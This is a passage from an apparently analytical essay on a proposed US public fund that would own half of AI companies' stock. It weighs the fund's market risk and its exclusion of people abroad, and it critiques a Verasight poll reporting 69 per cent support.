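AI shares can lose value quickly. They lost more than a trillion dollars in one week of 2026, according to Quartz, with chip makers hit hardest. If the companies in Sanders's estimate lost a quarter of their value, his fund would shrink from $7 trillion to $5.25 trillion, and a payment of 5 per cent of the fund would fall from $1,014 to about $761 per person. Cameron also doubts that the fund would be worth $7 trillion to begin with, since investors would pay less for companies that the government had half taken over and intended to slow down.

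Sanders's office replies that companies, not the federal government, would bear any losses. This is only half right, because the fund would lose as much as the private owners. But taxpayers would not have paid for the shares, so losses would reduce their gain rather than put them in debt.

A fall would do more harm once families relied on the payments. Alaska's oil fund, which Sanders cites as a model, paid each resident $3,284 in 2022 and only $1,000 in 2025. Part of that drop was political, because Alaska's legislators set the amount each year.

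To limit its risk, Norway's oil fund invests in thousands of companies around the world, as Zuckerman describes, while an AI fund would put everything into one industry. That concentration has an advantage for people who fear losing their jobs to AI, because the shares would probably be worth most if AI companies took over a large part of the world's work, which is also when those people would most need the money.

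### Who the funds leave out

According to the findings in Sanders's bill, AI draws on "humanity's collective intelligence" and must benefit humanity. Yet the bill would pay only people in the United States. If everyone on Earth had an equal claim to the $7 trillion, each person's share would be about $850, and a 5 per cent annual payment would be $43. Americans would receive 96 per cent less than Sanders proposes.

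A defender of the bill can reply that no world government exists to collect and distribute the money, and that a national fund is better than none. That justifies starting in one country, but Congress could still set aside a fixed percentage for people abroad, since the bill's own reasoning makes their moral claim hard to deny.

American ownership might make other countries less secure. Quartz calls this "the Huawei problem in reverse" because allies might distrust an AI company tied to the US government, as the United States distrusted Huawei, the Chinese equipment maker. A foreign hospital that relied on the company would have good reason to worry if the US government could order the company to cut off its service and also held half the company's votes.

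### The survey behind the 69 per cent

In July several news outlets reported that 69 per cent of Americans wanted AI companies to transfer half their stock to the public. The figure comes from the *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) by the polling company Verasight, which surveyed 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June and weighted the sample to resemble the US population.

Verasight asked a random half of its respondents about a proposal by "a Senator" to make AI companies "transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public". The other half read the same question with Sanders's name in it. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports the results by party.

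| Group | Support, "a Senator" | Support, Sanders named |
|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 69% | 64% |
| Democrats | 82% | Not reported |
| Independents | 77% | Not reported |
| Republicans | 59% | 48% |

The proposal is to the left of almost anything Congress has considered, yet a majority of Republicans backed it when they weren't told whose it was. Among Republicans who were told, support fell below a majority. The five-point drop in overall support is less certain, since the margin of error for each half of the sample is about four points.

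Much of the support for the unnamed senator's proposal was mild, with 48 per cent supporting it "somewhat" and only 21 per cent strongly. The question also had no "unsure" option. When other questions in the same survey included one, between 33 and 56 per cent of respondents chose it. If a third of respondents had no real view on the stock transfer and split evenly when made to choose, only about 52 per cent of the whole sample would actually favour it.

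The question's wording probably raised support too. "Owned by the American public" sounds better than "managed by a federal commission", and the question mentioned no costs, such as losses for pension funds that already own these shares. Stanciuc (2026), in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*, raises the same concern about wording and notes that critics expect such a law to discourage investment.

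### Trust in developers and in government

Distrust of developers may explain some of this support. In the same survey, 9 per cent thought AI companies proposed regulations mainly to protect the public, while 43 per cent thought they did so mainly to benefit themselves. When Verasight asked whom people trusted more to judge a model's safety, 30 per cent chose the US government and 14 per cent chose Anthropic, though 56 per cent did not know enough to answer. This suggests that a developer's good reputation matters little to most Americans, partly because they don't follow its conduct closely.

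Byrne cites a May poll of the British public by the Policy Institute at King's College London. In it, 7 per cent thought society would share AI's benefits fairly, while 65 per cent expected them to go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies.

The Verasight survey included no question about sharing with people abroad. Support for a fund that belongs to "the American public" is not evidence of support for paying Malawians, and the record of foreign aid suggests that such support would be weaker.

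### What people say and what they would give up

Supporting a law in a survey requires no sacrifice, unlike punishing a company. After OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, daily use of ChatGPT in the United States fell by only 2 per cent from the previous week.

The difference matters a lot to a company deciding whether to keep a promise. In the earlier calculation with δ = 0.9 and d = 20, the enforceable share is 72 if every cheated partner leaves. It falls to about 69 if 69 per cent of customers leave after each breach, and to about 12 if only 2 per cent leave.

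The 69 per cent may well have been sincere. A person could want the public to own half of OpenAI and still use ChatGPT every day, because one person who quits loses a useful tool and changes almost nothing, whereas a law binds every company at once. November's votes on data centres are better evidence that Americans will act against AI companies when a ballot lets them act together, though those voters were mostly restricting construction near their homes, a more immediate concern than who owns a company's shares.

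A survey could measure people's willingness to punish a developer by making them give up money to do it. It might offer users a small sum to stay with a developer that had broken a promise to share its profits, and count how many would instead switch to a slightly worse rival that had kept such a promise. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used a similar method when they offered money to users who would give up chatbots.
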